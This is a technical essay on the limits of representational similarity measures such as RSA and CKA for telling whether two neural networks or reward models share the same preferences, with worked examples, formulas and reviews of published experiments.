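The formula squares the variances, so a feature with nine times the variance of another has 81 times its weight. The weight of a preference therefore also depends on how the other 90 percent of the variance is distributed. If ten independent features split it equally, their squared variances add up to only 0.081, and networks that share only the preference score 0.11 instead of 0.012.

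The table shows the expected Pearson score of two networks that share a preference feature and nothing else. Subtracting an entry from 1 gives the expected score of two networks that share everything except the preference.

| Preference's share of variance | Rest in 1 feature | Rest in 10 equal features | Rest in 50 equal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
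| 10% | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 26% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

Every entry equals *p*²*D*, where *p* is the preference's share of the variance and *D* is the effective dimension. The effective dimension measures how widely variance is spread, and it also sets the chance baseline of CKA. A researcher who knows *p* and *D* can estimate the preference's weight before comparing any networks.

Brain data show that a few directions can dominate an RSA score. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) used RSA to compare scans of two people's visual cortex, then reduced one person's data to its ten leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance. The RSA correlation stayed nearly the same, so anything the two brains shared outside those ten directions had almost no effect on it.

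The same weakness appears when researchers use RSA to look for a single dimension. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) tested this on an embedding of objects. The embedding's high-variance dimensions capture broad categories such as food and animals, while its low-variance dimensions capture properties such as "fluffy/soft" or "orange". RSA had much less power to detect the low-variance dimensions. A method that isolated each dimension before testing it had a high detection rate for dimensions of high and low variance alike.

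A feature's share of the variance in a network's representations is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. *Representation biases* (2025) examined networks that made the same kind of classification from two features, and found that one feature could take up much more of the variance than the other. Networks trained only on hard-to-compute features sometimes looked more similar to networks that computed easy features from overlapping inputs than to others trained on the same task. Preferences probably take more computation to work out than topics do, so they may be similarly under-represented.

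### Measured shares in real networks

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, gives a simple way to measure the share. With *X* holding the centred activations and **ŵ** a direction of length one,

$$p = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X\hat{\mathbf{w}})}{\mathrm{trace}(\mathrm{Cov}(X))},$$

which is the variance along the direction divided by the total variance. The published figures closest to a preference direction concern related properties, such as support for a statement or its truth, so the 10 percent in the model is illustrative.

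Lu, Song and Wang (2025) report the highest share of activation variance for an evaluative direction, in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." At layer 28, the first principal component accounted for 26.3 percent of the variance and correlated 0.89 with the model's decision. This share is probably near the upper end, because the first principal component has the largest share of any direction by definition, every prompt asked for a judgement, and the researchers balanced the statements between ones the model supported and ones it opposed.

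Zhao's own measurements are much lower. She scored 636 short sentences by the state of mind they express, from collapse to compassion, and fitted a direction to the scores in each of five models. These directions accounted for between 1.6 and 4.8 percent of the variance. Even so, removing the 4.8 percent direction, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cut the share of the variation in scores that a linear readout could explain from 78 to 27 percent.

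The choice of items can greatly change the share of variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted directions that separate true from false statements in layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The truth direction accounted for 29.3 percent of the variance for statements that joined two claims about which country a city is in. For single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", it accounted for 1.0 percent, although true and false sums were still separable.

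The same study reports the largest share of any direction at right angles to the truth direction, which puts bounds on the truth direction's weight in an RSA score. If the directions were independent, two networks that shared only the truth direction would score between 0.40 and 0.72 on the joined claims and below 0.001 on the sums. The truth direction in the same layer can therefore account for much of the score or almost none of it, depending on the items.

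A direction can also lie outside the part of the space that dominates the score. *Reading the Room* (2026) found such a direction in a recurrent world model, a network that predicts how its environment will develop. The direction tracks the model's confusion and lies at 88 degrees to the space spanned by the top 50 principal components. An RSA score for such a network would give almost no evidence of whether another network tracked confusion in the same way.

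There is good evidence that a direction for preferences exists and affects choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and fitted a direction to the utilities. Its predictions correlated 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks. They then added the direction to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. Shifts of 6 percent of the average activation length in either direction moved the probability of choosing the first task between about 1 percent and about 99 percent. Because such small shifts decided the choice, a preference could govern behaviour while accounting for little of the variance.

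### Where the model is too simple

Topic and preference are independent in the model, but not in real networks. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the Gemma experiments, found that Gemma strongly preferred maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests. The topic feature therefore already contains part of the preference. Two networks that share topics would have a high score whether both like maths or one likes it and the other avoids it.

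The features in the model also have the same variance in both networks. If feature *k* has variance *a*ₖ in one and *b*ₖ in the other, the correlation becomes

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{shared}} a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2\,\sum_k b_k^2}}.$$

Suppose both networks have the same topic and preference features, but topic accounts for 90 percent of the variance in one and 10 percent in the other. Their score is 0.18/0.82, or 0.22, although they share every feature.

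The simple model of several normally distributed features fits some networks poorly. *Don't Ask* (2026) notes that Gemma 3 concentrates a large share of its activation variance in one coordinate. A Euclidean distance that includes this coordinate may depend on little else. When the researchers did not adjust for variance before looking for directions that separate opposite answers, the separation collapsed or changed sign across whole ranges of layers.

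Correlated features cause a related problem because they act like a single feature with more variance, which raises their squared weight. This may help explain why, in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025), RSA became markedly worse at identifying the right model as the irrelevant features became more correlated with each other.

Finally, a preference may not have a single direction. Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to each other that all tracked Gemma's preferences, so the variance along any one of them may understate the total. When they left out one source of tasks and refitted the direction, its cosine similarity to the original (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the linear readout that is standard in reward models. In a language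 model, a linear readout is an assumption about how the network turns activations into choices, and the formula does not cover preferences that depend nonlinearly on activations.

### Reversing every preference

Even if preference accounted for all of the variance, RSA could not detect a reversed preference, because distances have no sign. Network A's activations for the four outcomes are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2). With readout weights of (1, 1), the utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the network chooses outcome 4 over outcome 1 with a probability of 99.3 percent. With weights of (−1, −1), the utilities are 0, −1, −2 and −5, and the probability is 0.7 percent. The second readout reverses every preference, but the activations and the distances between them are the same, so the RSA score is 1.

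Applying RSA to the utilities, with |*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ| as the distance between two outcomes, doesn't solve this problem, because the distance is the same for *u* and −*u*. The four outcomes have utility gaps of 1, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3 under either readout, so RSA on the utilities also gives 1, whereas correlating the utilities directly gives −1.

A third readout, with weights of (1, −1), separates the three comparisons further. Each row of the table compares network A, which has weights of (1, 1), to a copy with the same activations but the weights shown.

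| Weights in the copy | Utilities in the copy | RSA on activations | RSA on utilities | Direct correlation of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0, −1, −2, −5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 0, 1, −2, 1 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.22 |

RSA on activations gives 1 in every row because it doesn't use the readout. RSA on utilities depends on the readout, but it gives the same score for agreement and reversal.

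For normally distributed utilities with a direct correlation of *r*, RSA on squared utility differences has an expected Pearson score of *r*². Correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 both give 0.81, and weak correlations give scores near zero. For example, Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma-3-27B's utilities again after giving it a prompt describing an evil character. These utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with those of the default assistant, which would give an RSA score of about 0.02.

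Direct correlation works for utilities because each network assigns one number to each outcome, and the outcomes are the same across networks. RSA isn't needed to deal with unmatched units here. Correlation also ignores differences in scale, which is useful for reward models because their scores can have very different ranges. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found such differences when it compared models by correlating their scores for the same one-token responses.

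Some practical methods also change the readout and leave the representation alone. *HARVE* (2026) edits only the final weights of a reward model, to make it less sensitive to features that raise a response's score without making the response better. The edited model has an RSA score of exactly 1 with the original at the final hidden layer, even though the edit is meant to change which responses it prefers. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) treats every principal component of a model's embeddings as a possible preference direction. This gives 2,048 directions in Gemma-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and any linear preference is a weighted sum of them. Flipping the sign of every weight produces the opposite preference from the same embeddings.

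## What does a score near one show?

A score near one shows that two networks put the distances between the tested items in nearly the same order, at the layers the researcher compared. If the score is 0.95, the distances are roughly normally distributed, and we pick two pairs of items at random, the same pair will be further apart in both networks about nine times in ten. With many items and layers chosen in advance, chance can't explain so close a match, although shared structure in the inputs still might. The score also covers only the items in the test, so two networks that arrange medical and financial outcomes alike could arrange political ones quite differently.

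Whether the networks also share preferences depends on their readouts, which the calculation does not include. Theory still gives good reason to expect some connection.

### Agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that linear CKA measures how well simple readouts of two networks agree, averaged over many possible targets. A target is a list **z** with one number per item, such as a list of utilities. Let *X* hold the first network's centred activations for *n* items. The best readout weights **w** for this target are those that maximise

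$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbf{z}^{\top}X\mathbf{w} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}G\,\mathbf{w}.$$

The first term grows as the outputs *X***w** match the target more closely. The second is a penalty set by the matrix *G*. If it penalises only large weights, *G* is a constant *b* times the identity matrix, and the solution is **w** = *X*ᵀ**z**/(*nb*). The second network, with activations *Y*, gets its own weights **v** in the same way. The agreement between the networks on this target is the inner product of their outputs, (*X***w**) · (*Y***v**). Harvey and co-authors obtain linear CKA by averaging this agreement over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rescaling it so that identical outputs give one.

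A researcher who can read a preference from one network therefore has some reason to expect to read it from another network when the CKA between them is high. But a preference is a single target, and the average can be high even when agreement on that target is poor. High-variance features also count for more in the average, because their readouts produce larger outputs. This is why two networks with the same topic feature and unrelated preferences could score 0.988 in the earlier example, where their readouts agree almost perfectly about topics but not at all about either network's preferences.

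If the penalty applies to the size of the outputs instead of the weights, the same derivation gives canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which matches directions in two networks regardless of how much variance each direction has. The two networks above share one of their two features, so their CCA score, the average squared correlation, is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if they shared the preference instead of the topic. However, CCA is hard to use on language models because it becomes uninformative in very wide layers.

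Harvey and colleagues also derive the highest and lowest agreement the two networks can have on any target. These values are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the networks' inner products. In the topic example, the lowest agreement is no higher than zero. They suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could compute the agreement for one chosen target. A network's utilities would be a natural choice.

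Their results cover CKA, CCA and two related measures, but not RSA. Squared Euclidean distances and centred inner products determine each other, so RSA starts from the same information as CKA. But RSA then keeps only the order of the distances, which removes the exact link to readouts. Procrustes distance is more firmly linked to readouts, since a small distance guarantees a small average difference between them.

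Even perfect agreement between the best readouts would show only what a researcher could read from the networks. A network may have learned a different readout. For example, one of the two reward models tracks only accuracy and the other only polish, but a fitted readout might recover either quality from either model. Harvey and colleagues treat linear decoding as a proxy for a system's function, and allow that it may be imperfect.

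### Identical representations with different training updates

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a more formal limit. The paper calls a measure "representation-only" if it depends only on the activations for a shared set of items, and not on the network's errors or training gradients. RSA and CKA are both representation-only. Sweeney shows that for any such measure, there are two tasks with identical representations for which training would change the readout in completely different ways.

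The construction uses two tasks that share a network and an output layer but have no labels in common. For example, one task might use outputs 1 to 10 for kinds of animal and the other outputs 11 to 20 for kinds of vehicle. Each task ignores the other's outputs, so its error vector **e** (the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities) is zero outside its own block. The gradient for the readout weights combines the activation **a** with the error, and the inner product of two gradients **g** and **g**′ is

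$$\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{g}' = (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}')(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{e}').$$

The blocks don't overlap, so **e** · **e**′ is zero whatever the activations are. Sweeney compares tasks by Fisher alignment, which is the average squared inner product of their gradients, rescaled so that a task compared with itself gets one. The two tasks have a Fisher alignment of zero, but their activations are identical, so RSA and CKA both give one. No formula could therefore convert a CKA score into a Fisher alignment.

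Sweeney also tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. He kept the prompts the same and changed only the word that the model had to produce as the label, which left the activations identical. He then tried to pick the source task whose training would transfer best to a target task. Choosing by activation similarity identified the best source 20 percent of the time, no better than chance, while choosing by his estimate of Fisher alignment identified it 66.7 percent of the time. This advantage over measures based only on activations largely disappeared on 100 domains that differed in more natural ways. He does not claim that CKA is always uninformative.

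The theorem applies to preferences only indirectly. It is about how further training would change a network, whereas a shared preference is about the choices the network makes now. A standard reward model also has a single output, so two reward models cannot have separate blocks of labels. Fisher alignment would be a poor test of shared preferences because it squares the inner product, which removes the sign. Suppose two training sets contain the same pairs of responses with opposite labels, and training starts from a readout of zeros. The two sets push the weights in exactly opposite directions, yet their Fisher alignment is one.

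### Ten readouts on one frozen network

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained a reward model from Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, on about 50,000 human and synthetic preference pairs. They then attached nine more readouts, froze the rest of the network, and trained all ten readouts, each with 2,048 weights, on the same data. The ten reward models share every activation below the readout, so any two have an RSA score of exactly 1 at the layer directly below it.

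Their rewards still differed. For each preferred response in four sets of test questions, the researchers computed the variance of the ten rewards. They report variances from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 on every set, although their plot caption gives a maximum of about 10. A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of two units, and a lead of that size would turn even odds into a clear preference.

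Reward models can show this variance and still have the same preferences, because they learn from comparisons, and adding 5 to every reward changes no choice. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also looked at the reward for the preferred response minus the reward for the rejected one, which removes any such offset. They found that this difference also varied substantially between the models and concluded that the models had learned different preferences.

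That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If three models give the preferred response leads of 2, 4 and 6 units, the variance of the lead is 4, but all three choose the same response. They differ only in how strongly they prefer it, with probabilities of 88, 98 and 99.8 percent. The researchers do not report how often the ten models disagreed on which response was better, which is needed to support the conclusion.

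The ten readouts also trained for only 2,060 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Their optimiser typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so no weight is likely to have moved much more than 0.02, about the usual size of a random starting weight in a layer this wide. Some of the variation may therefore be left over from initialisation, and longer training might have reduced it. The experiment still shows that an ordinary training procedure can produce noticeably different rewards from identical representations.

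### Large changes in performance with CKA above 0.999

Training can also change what a network does while barely changing its representations. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) followed language models through two stages of additional training. The first, which they call mid-training, used about 27 billion tokens of mostly mathematical, scientific and programming text. The second was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions to problems. They fed the same texts to each model before and after reinforcement learning, averaged the activations over each text, and computed linear CKA at every layer.

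| Model | Lowest CKA in any layer, before vs after | Maths problems solved before | Maths problems solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 (8B) | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H (8B) | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

The CKA values in the table are for school mathematics problems; the values for encyclopaedia and web text were slightly higher. The success rates come from 200 other problems that the models had not trained on. The best Granite model's average score across mathematics, coding and science benchmarks also rose with reinforcement learning, from 29.5 to 41.8 points.

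The CKA scores used only 200 texts of each kind, which is few for layers with thousands of units and could raise the score expected by chance. The scores hardly moved when the researchers repeatedly recomputed them on random subsets of 100 texts. This tests for random variation but not for upward bias, which would affect every subset. However, with the same 200 texts of each kind, CKA fell to about 0.41 in one Nemotron-H layer after mid-training, so the chance score there was probably not very high. Reinforcement learning also left about 95 percent of the weights within 1 percent of their earlier values, so the representations do seem to have changed very little.

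Such a small change can still matter, partly because these models solve problems by writing long chains of reasoning. LLaMA's typical solution was over 1,000 tokens long. As an illustration, a model with a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each of 1,000 tokens would finish without one 37 percent of the time. Halving that chance would raise this to 61 percent. A slight adjustment to each step could therefore produce a gain as large as LLaMA's, but CKA on fixed texts would measure only the slight adjustment.

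A feature can also change completely between two networks with a CKA of 0.9993. In the model with independent features, two networks with an effective dimension of ten would get this score if they shared everything except one feature with 0.8 percent of the variance. With an effective dimension of two, that feature could have 1.9 percent, which is more than the smallest share Zhao measured for her state-of-mind directions.

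The training rewarded correct reasoning, so *PRISM* doesn't show that a model's preferences can change this much at such a high CKA. They probably can, since small shifts along one direction reversed Gemma's choices between tasks. Making the same comparison before and after training that changes a model's preferences would settle the question.

### Raising the score without changing the outputs

Researchers can also deliberately change a similarity score while barely changing the network's behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes how Davari and colleagues did this by modifying the representations in several layers so that CKA between them took values chosen in advance.

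A single outlying outcome can push CKA close to one even when the networks are unrelated. Two unrelated networks with an effective dimension of ten, compared on 100 outcomes, have an expected CKA of about 0.10. Suppose we move the same outcome in both networks to 20 times the typical distance from the centre, in a direction where the readout has no weight. The utilities stay the same, but CKA rises to 0.99 because that outcome's self-product dominates both tables. RSA rises only to about 0.06, since it ranks the distances and few of them involve this outcome.

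To raise RSA, one has to move more items. If we shift the same fifty outcomes far enough in both networks, the 2,500 distances between shifted and unshifted outcomes become the largest in each. Suppose the order of the distances is otherwise unrelated, and the shift has sorted them into blocks that contain fractions *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on of the total. The expected score is then

$$\rho_s \approx 1 - \sum_k f_k^3,$$

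which gives 0.75 for these two blocks. A smaller shift in a second direction, which splits each half in two, creates four blocks and raises the score to 0.94. The two networks still have nothing in common except the grouping we imposed, and their choices are exactly what they were before.

Ordinary data can produce the same pattern, because items often fall into categories within categories. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this kind of misleading agreement a "mimic effect" in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). Their simplest demonstration uses two systems that transform their inputs by known and very different functions. One compares items by the straight-line distance between them and the other by the angle between them. The two systems' geometries are highly correlated on a set of birds and bicycles, where items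 that are close in distance also happen to be close in angle, but the correlation is low on a set of dogs and aeroplanes, where this coincidence is absent.

The systems are the same in both tests, so the high score reflects the choice of items. Dujmović and colleagues found similar effects in comparisons involving trained networks and brain recordings. They argue that such effects are likely in practice because common data sets have hierarchical categories. A set of outcomes sorted into health, money and the environment, each with its own subtopics, is hierarchical too.

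Similarity scores are still related to function. The survey also describes a study that deleted units from image classifiers and compared how much their behaviour changed with how much several similarity measures changed. CKA and Procrustes distance tracked the changes in behaviour better than measures based on CCA did. In another study, on a language model and an image model, Procrustes distance generally did better than CKA. These are correlations across many networks, so they are better evidence for using the scores to find pairs worth examining than for drawing a conclusion about any one pair.

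On unusual inputs, CKA can also disagree with a direct test of function, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and see whether the combination works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that the two measures could differ significantly on inputs altered so that the first network represents them just as it represents the originals.

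### Similar distances from differently organised units

RSA compares how a network arranges items, so it gives little information about how the network divides work among its units. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) varied this division. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave some an extra training objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5 percent of digits correctly.

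The researchers then compared each kind with the ordinary networks, using 20 training runs of each. RSA was 0.958 for ordinary networks and 0.961 for specialised ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both. They also measured "encoding similarity", which compares how the units are arranged according to the inputs each one responds to. It was 0.958 for ordinary networks and 0.502 for specialised ones. The specialised networks averaged 28.2 percent accuracy on heavily blurred digits, slightly worse than the ordinary networks' 31.8 percent.

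The dissociation is less complete than it first appears. When the researchers pushed much harder for specialisation, RSA fell to about 0.90. The difference on blurred images was statistically significant only when averaged over the heaviest levels of blur, not at any one of those levels. The researchers also acknowledge that their extra objective changed both the sharpness of the units' responses and the connections between units, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of organisation.

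Some differences in organisation have no effect on choices. If we rotate a layer's activations and rotate the readout weights to match, each unit responds to different things but every utility stays the same, even for outcomes outside the test. A low encoding similarity is therefore not evidence of different preferences. RSA ignores rotation by design, which is an advantage here. The results on blurred digits are more relevant to preferences because they suggest that networks with matching scores can behave differently on inputs unlike those compared.

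One defence of RSA and CKA is that nobody designed them to show that two networks work by the same mechanism. Bertram and colleagues accept this. They credit earlier work, including Harvey and colleagues', with showing that the measures concern what a readout can extract, and say their own results limit the conclusions one can draw from the measures without invalidating them.

The reply is a fair defense of the measures, but not of how people sometimes use them. Dujmović and colleagues observe that researchers who write "similarity in representations" as shorthand for similar geometry often invite readers to conclude that the systems also share mechanisms. They cite published comparisons of image-recognition networks with the visual cortex as examples. Inferring from an RSA score of 0.95 that two reward models have the same values would be the same mistake.

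## What does a score near zero show?

A score near zero shows that the order of distances in one network barely predicts the order in the other, for the tested items and compared layers. This conclusion requires first ruling out a low noise ceiling and a calibration threshold that turns weak but real agreement into a zero.

Once a researcher has dealt with both, a low score supports the conclusion that different features dominate the two geometries. In the model with independent features, a score of 0.05 between two networks with an effective dimension of ten rules out any single shared feature that accounts for more than about 7 percent of the variance in both. It doesn't rule out many small shared features. Two such networks could share a hundred features that each account for 0.5 percent of the variance, half of the total, and score only 0.025.

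The score of 0.012 between networks with identical preferences therefore reflected a real difference in something other than preferences. Two networks can also score near zero when they compute exactly the same thing.

### Identical outputs from different geometries

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how this happens in a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to analyse completely. The network multiplies an input **x** by a table of input weights *W*₁ to get the hidden representation **h**, then multiplies **h** by readout weights *W*₂ to get the output:

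$$\mathbf{h} = W_1\mathbf{x}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_2\mathbf{h} = W_2W_1\mathbf{x}.$$

The output depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ keeps this product the same but can change the hidden representations. The tenfold stretch of network B was a change of this kind.

The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need. Inputs often vary in more ways than the outputs require, and *W*₁ can copy the surplus differences into **h** as long as *W*₂ ignores them or cancels them out. Braun and his co-authors show that whenever the weights reach the lowest possible training error, the hidden representations of all the items together have the form

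$$H = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top}X + \Gamma P X.$$

The task fixes *V*, which picks out the input directions that matter, and *S*, which holds their strengths. *P* keeps only the input directions that vary in the data but don't matter. *Q* and Γ are almost completely free, so the first term allows stretching and the second allows information the task doesn't need.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose a network receives three independent inputs with equal variance and must output 9*x*₁ and *x*₂. All four networks in the table do this exactly. The last column gives the expected Pearson correlation between each network's squared distances and the first network's, calculated with the earlier formula for features with unequal variances.

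| Hidden activations | Readout weights | Expected score against the first network |
|---|---|---|
| 3*x*₁, *x*₂, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0.1*x*₁, 10*x*₂, 0 | 90, 0.1, 0 | 0.11 |
| 3*x*₁, *x*₂, 10*x*₃ | 3, 1, 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1*x*₁, *x*₂, 10*x*₃ | 90, 1, 0 | 0.001 |

The second network stretches the features differently, the third adds an input that the task doesn't use, and the fourth does both. The fourth network's outputs match the first's on every possible input, yet its score is 0.001, which looks like no relation.

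Braun and colleagues gave a network the task of linking 16 items, such as a pea, to their places in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solve the task while making the table of hidden activations look like an elephant when displayed as an image. The resulting similarity matrix is highly structured, but its structure is unrelated to the hierarchy.

### Solutions with a unique geometry

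The freedom disappears if we also require the network to keep the right quantities small. Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution by what they minimise besides the training error. "Size" in the table means the sum of squared entries.

| Type of solution | What else it minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | Size of the product *W*₂*W*₁ | Almost any |
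| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of *W*₂ | Unique, reflecting the targets |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of *W*₁ plus size of *W*₂ | Unique, reflecting inputs and targets |

The least-squares condition doesn't help because it constrains only the product of the layers' weight matrices, and different matrices can have the same product. All four networks in the earlier example are least-squares solutions.

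Minimising the weights themselves does fix the division. To multiply *x*₁ by nine, a network can use any two weights whose product is nine. The squares of 1 and 9 add up to 82, while those of 3 and 3 add up to 18, the minimum. The same reasoning gives weights of 1 and 1 for *x*₂, and any weight on *x*₃ would add to the total. The first network in the example is therefore a minimum weight-norm solution, and all other such solutions are rotations or reflections of it, with identical distances.

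To see how RSA behaves, the researchers set up a random task with six inputs, two outputs, 16 hidden units and four items. They moved each network's weights at random for 100 steps while keeping it within one type of solution. At each step, they correlated the Euclidean distances in one network with those in another. Scores that involved a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, but a minimum weight-norm network and a minimum representation-norm network that computed the same function didn't match perfectly, because each type has its own geometry.

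The simulation uses only four items, so scores can vary widely by chance, and the published trajectories are single examples. It is therefore a poor guide to how low scores would fall with hundreds of items. The proofs don't depend on the simulation and hold for any training data.

### What pushes networks towards the same geometry?

Noise in the inputs doesn't favor one least-squares solution over another, because the error it adds is proportional to the size of *W*₂*W*₁, which is the same for all of them. Good performance on new data doesn't either, since it also depends only on this product.

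Noise in the weights is different. An error in a readout weight grows with the activation it multiplies, and an error in an input weight grows with the readout weight that follows. With suitably scaled noise and *P* items, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 + c\Big),$$

where *c* is the same for every solution. Only minimum representation-norm solutions make this as small as possible, so a network that is as robust as it can be to noise in its weights must have their geometry. If we scale the inputs in the example so that the squares of each add up to one over the items, the first two terms come to 20 for the first network and about 8,200 for the fourth.

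Nonlinear networks can also behave the same way with different internal representations. Braun and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits with 1,024 hidden units and rearranged its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified any training image. They also altered eight trained classifiers in ways that leave every output the same, such as adding units that the readout ignores. When they added noise to the weights, the classifiers with rescaled, surplus or duplicated units lost accuracy faster than the originals.

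The researchers built these networks deliberately, and ordinary training may not produce anything like them. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) suggests that the starting weights matter. It solves the learning equations of a two-layer linear network and shows that small random starting weights make *Q* almost a rotation, so separately trained networks end up with nearly the same distances between items, even though their individual units respond differently. The paper also compares two networks trained from small weights with two trained from large ones, and only the small-weight pair has matching similarity matrices. Large random weights already carry many input differences into the hidden layer, and nothing in training pushes the network to remove those that don't increase its error.

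Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure towards robust or small weights could explain why separately trained networks often resemble each other. They describe this as a bias of training, which a researcher can't assume is present in any particular case.

### Different routes to the same hard function

Training can also produce different geometries when a function is hard to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks with four hidden layers to report two yes-or-no features of a list of binary inputs. The easiest feature was the value of a single input, and a much harder one was whether an odd number of four particular inputs were on. The networks generally reported their features with more than 95 percent accuracy on new inputs, and often with 100 percent.

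The researchers then used RSA, with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation, to compare networks trained on different pairs of features, with five training runs per pair. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features scored as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave much the same pattern. A researcher who picked the most similar network by RSA could therefore pick one that computes something else. The result only concerns which pairs score higher, so it doesn't show that networks with the same function score zero.

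One likely reason is that a hard function can be broken down in several ways. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on and that they are not both on. It can also check whether only the first is on, then whether only the second is on. Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ, and those results account for some of the variance in the hidden layers.

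The order in which a network learns features also affects how much of the variance each one takes up. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on an easy and a hard feature at the same time, the easy one took up far more of the variance. The top two principal components were enough to recover the easy feature perfectly, but recovering the hard feature above chance required at least four. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance, and the gap closed when the researchers also counted the variance due to every pattern of inputs relevant to the hard feature.

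Networks with similar behaviour can therefore have different representations because they learned the same things in a different order. Two language models that acquire the same preference at different stages of training might have different geometries for that reason alone, although these experiments used only small networks and artificial tasks.

### Nearly equal probabilities

Language models output a probability for each possible next token, and two models are unlikely to give exactly the same ones. At the last step, a model combines its final representation **f**(*x*) of the text with a vector **g**(*y*) for each token:

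$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{f}(x)\cdot\mathbf{g}(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\mathbf{f}(x)\cdot\mathbf{g}(y')}}.$$

If two models of this form have the same number of dimensions, use all of them, and give identical probabilities, an invertible linear map turns one model's final representations into the other's. This map can stretch the representations, so even identical probabilities don't guarantee a high RSA score.

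Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly identical probabilities guarantee even less representational similarity than identical ones do. They measure how much two models differ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(*p*/*p*′) over the inputs and over outputs drawn from the first model, where *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities that the first and second models assign. It is zero only if the models' probabilities are the same.

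In their construction, the vectors for several labels sit around a circle, and the representation of each input is closest to the vector for its correct label. A second model has the labels in a shuffled order around the circle, and each cluster of inputs moves with its label. Lengthening all the label vectors in both models makes each model more certain of the correct label, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. The representations stay where they were, and no linear map turns one set into the other.

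In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 with label vectors of length 3 to 0.0001 with vectors of length 18. The average canonical correlation, which would be 1 if a linear map related the representations, never rose above 0.001.

The two models do differ in how they rank the unlikely labels. Shown a cat, one might put "dog" second and the other "ship". This barely affects the divergence when both are nearly certain of "cat", but a disagreement about second place matters for preferences. Two networks could almost always pick the same best outcome from a list but order the rest differently. A low similarity score would then reflect a real difference in preferences that is hard to see in their usual choices.

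Nielsen and colleagues found a similar shuffling in image classifiers trained in the ordinary way. In one training run, the truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) and an average canonical correlation of 0.55. But their divergence was about 1.13, which is not small for a task with ten labels. So similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations, but this example is weak evidence that models with a tiny divergence differ this much in practice.

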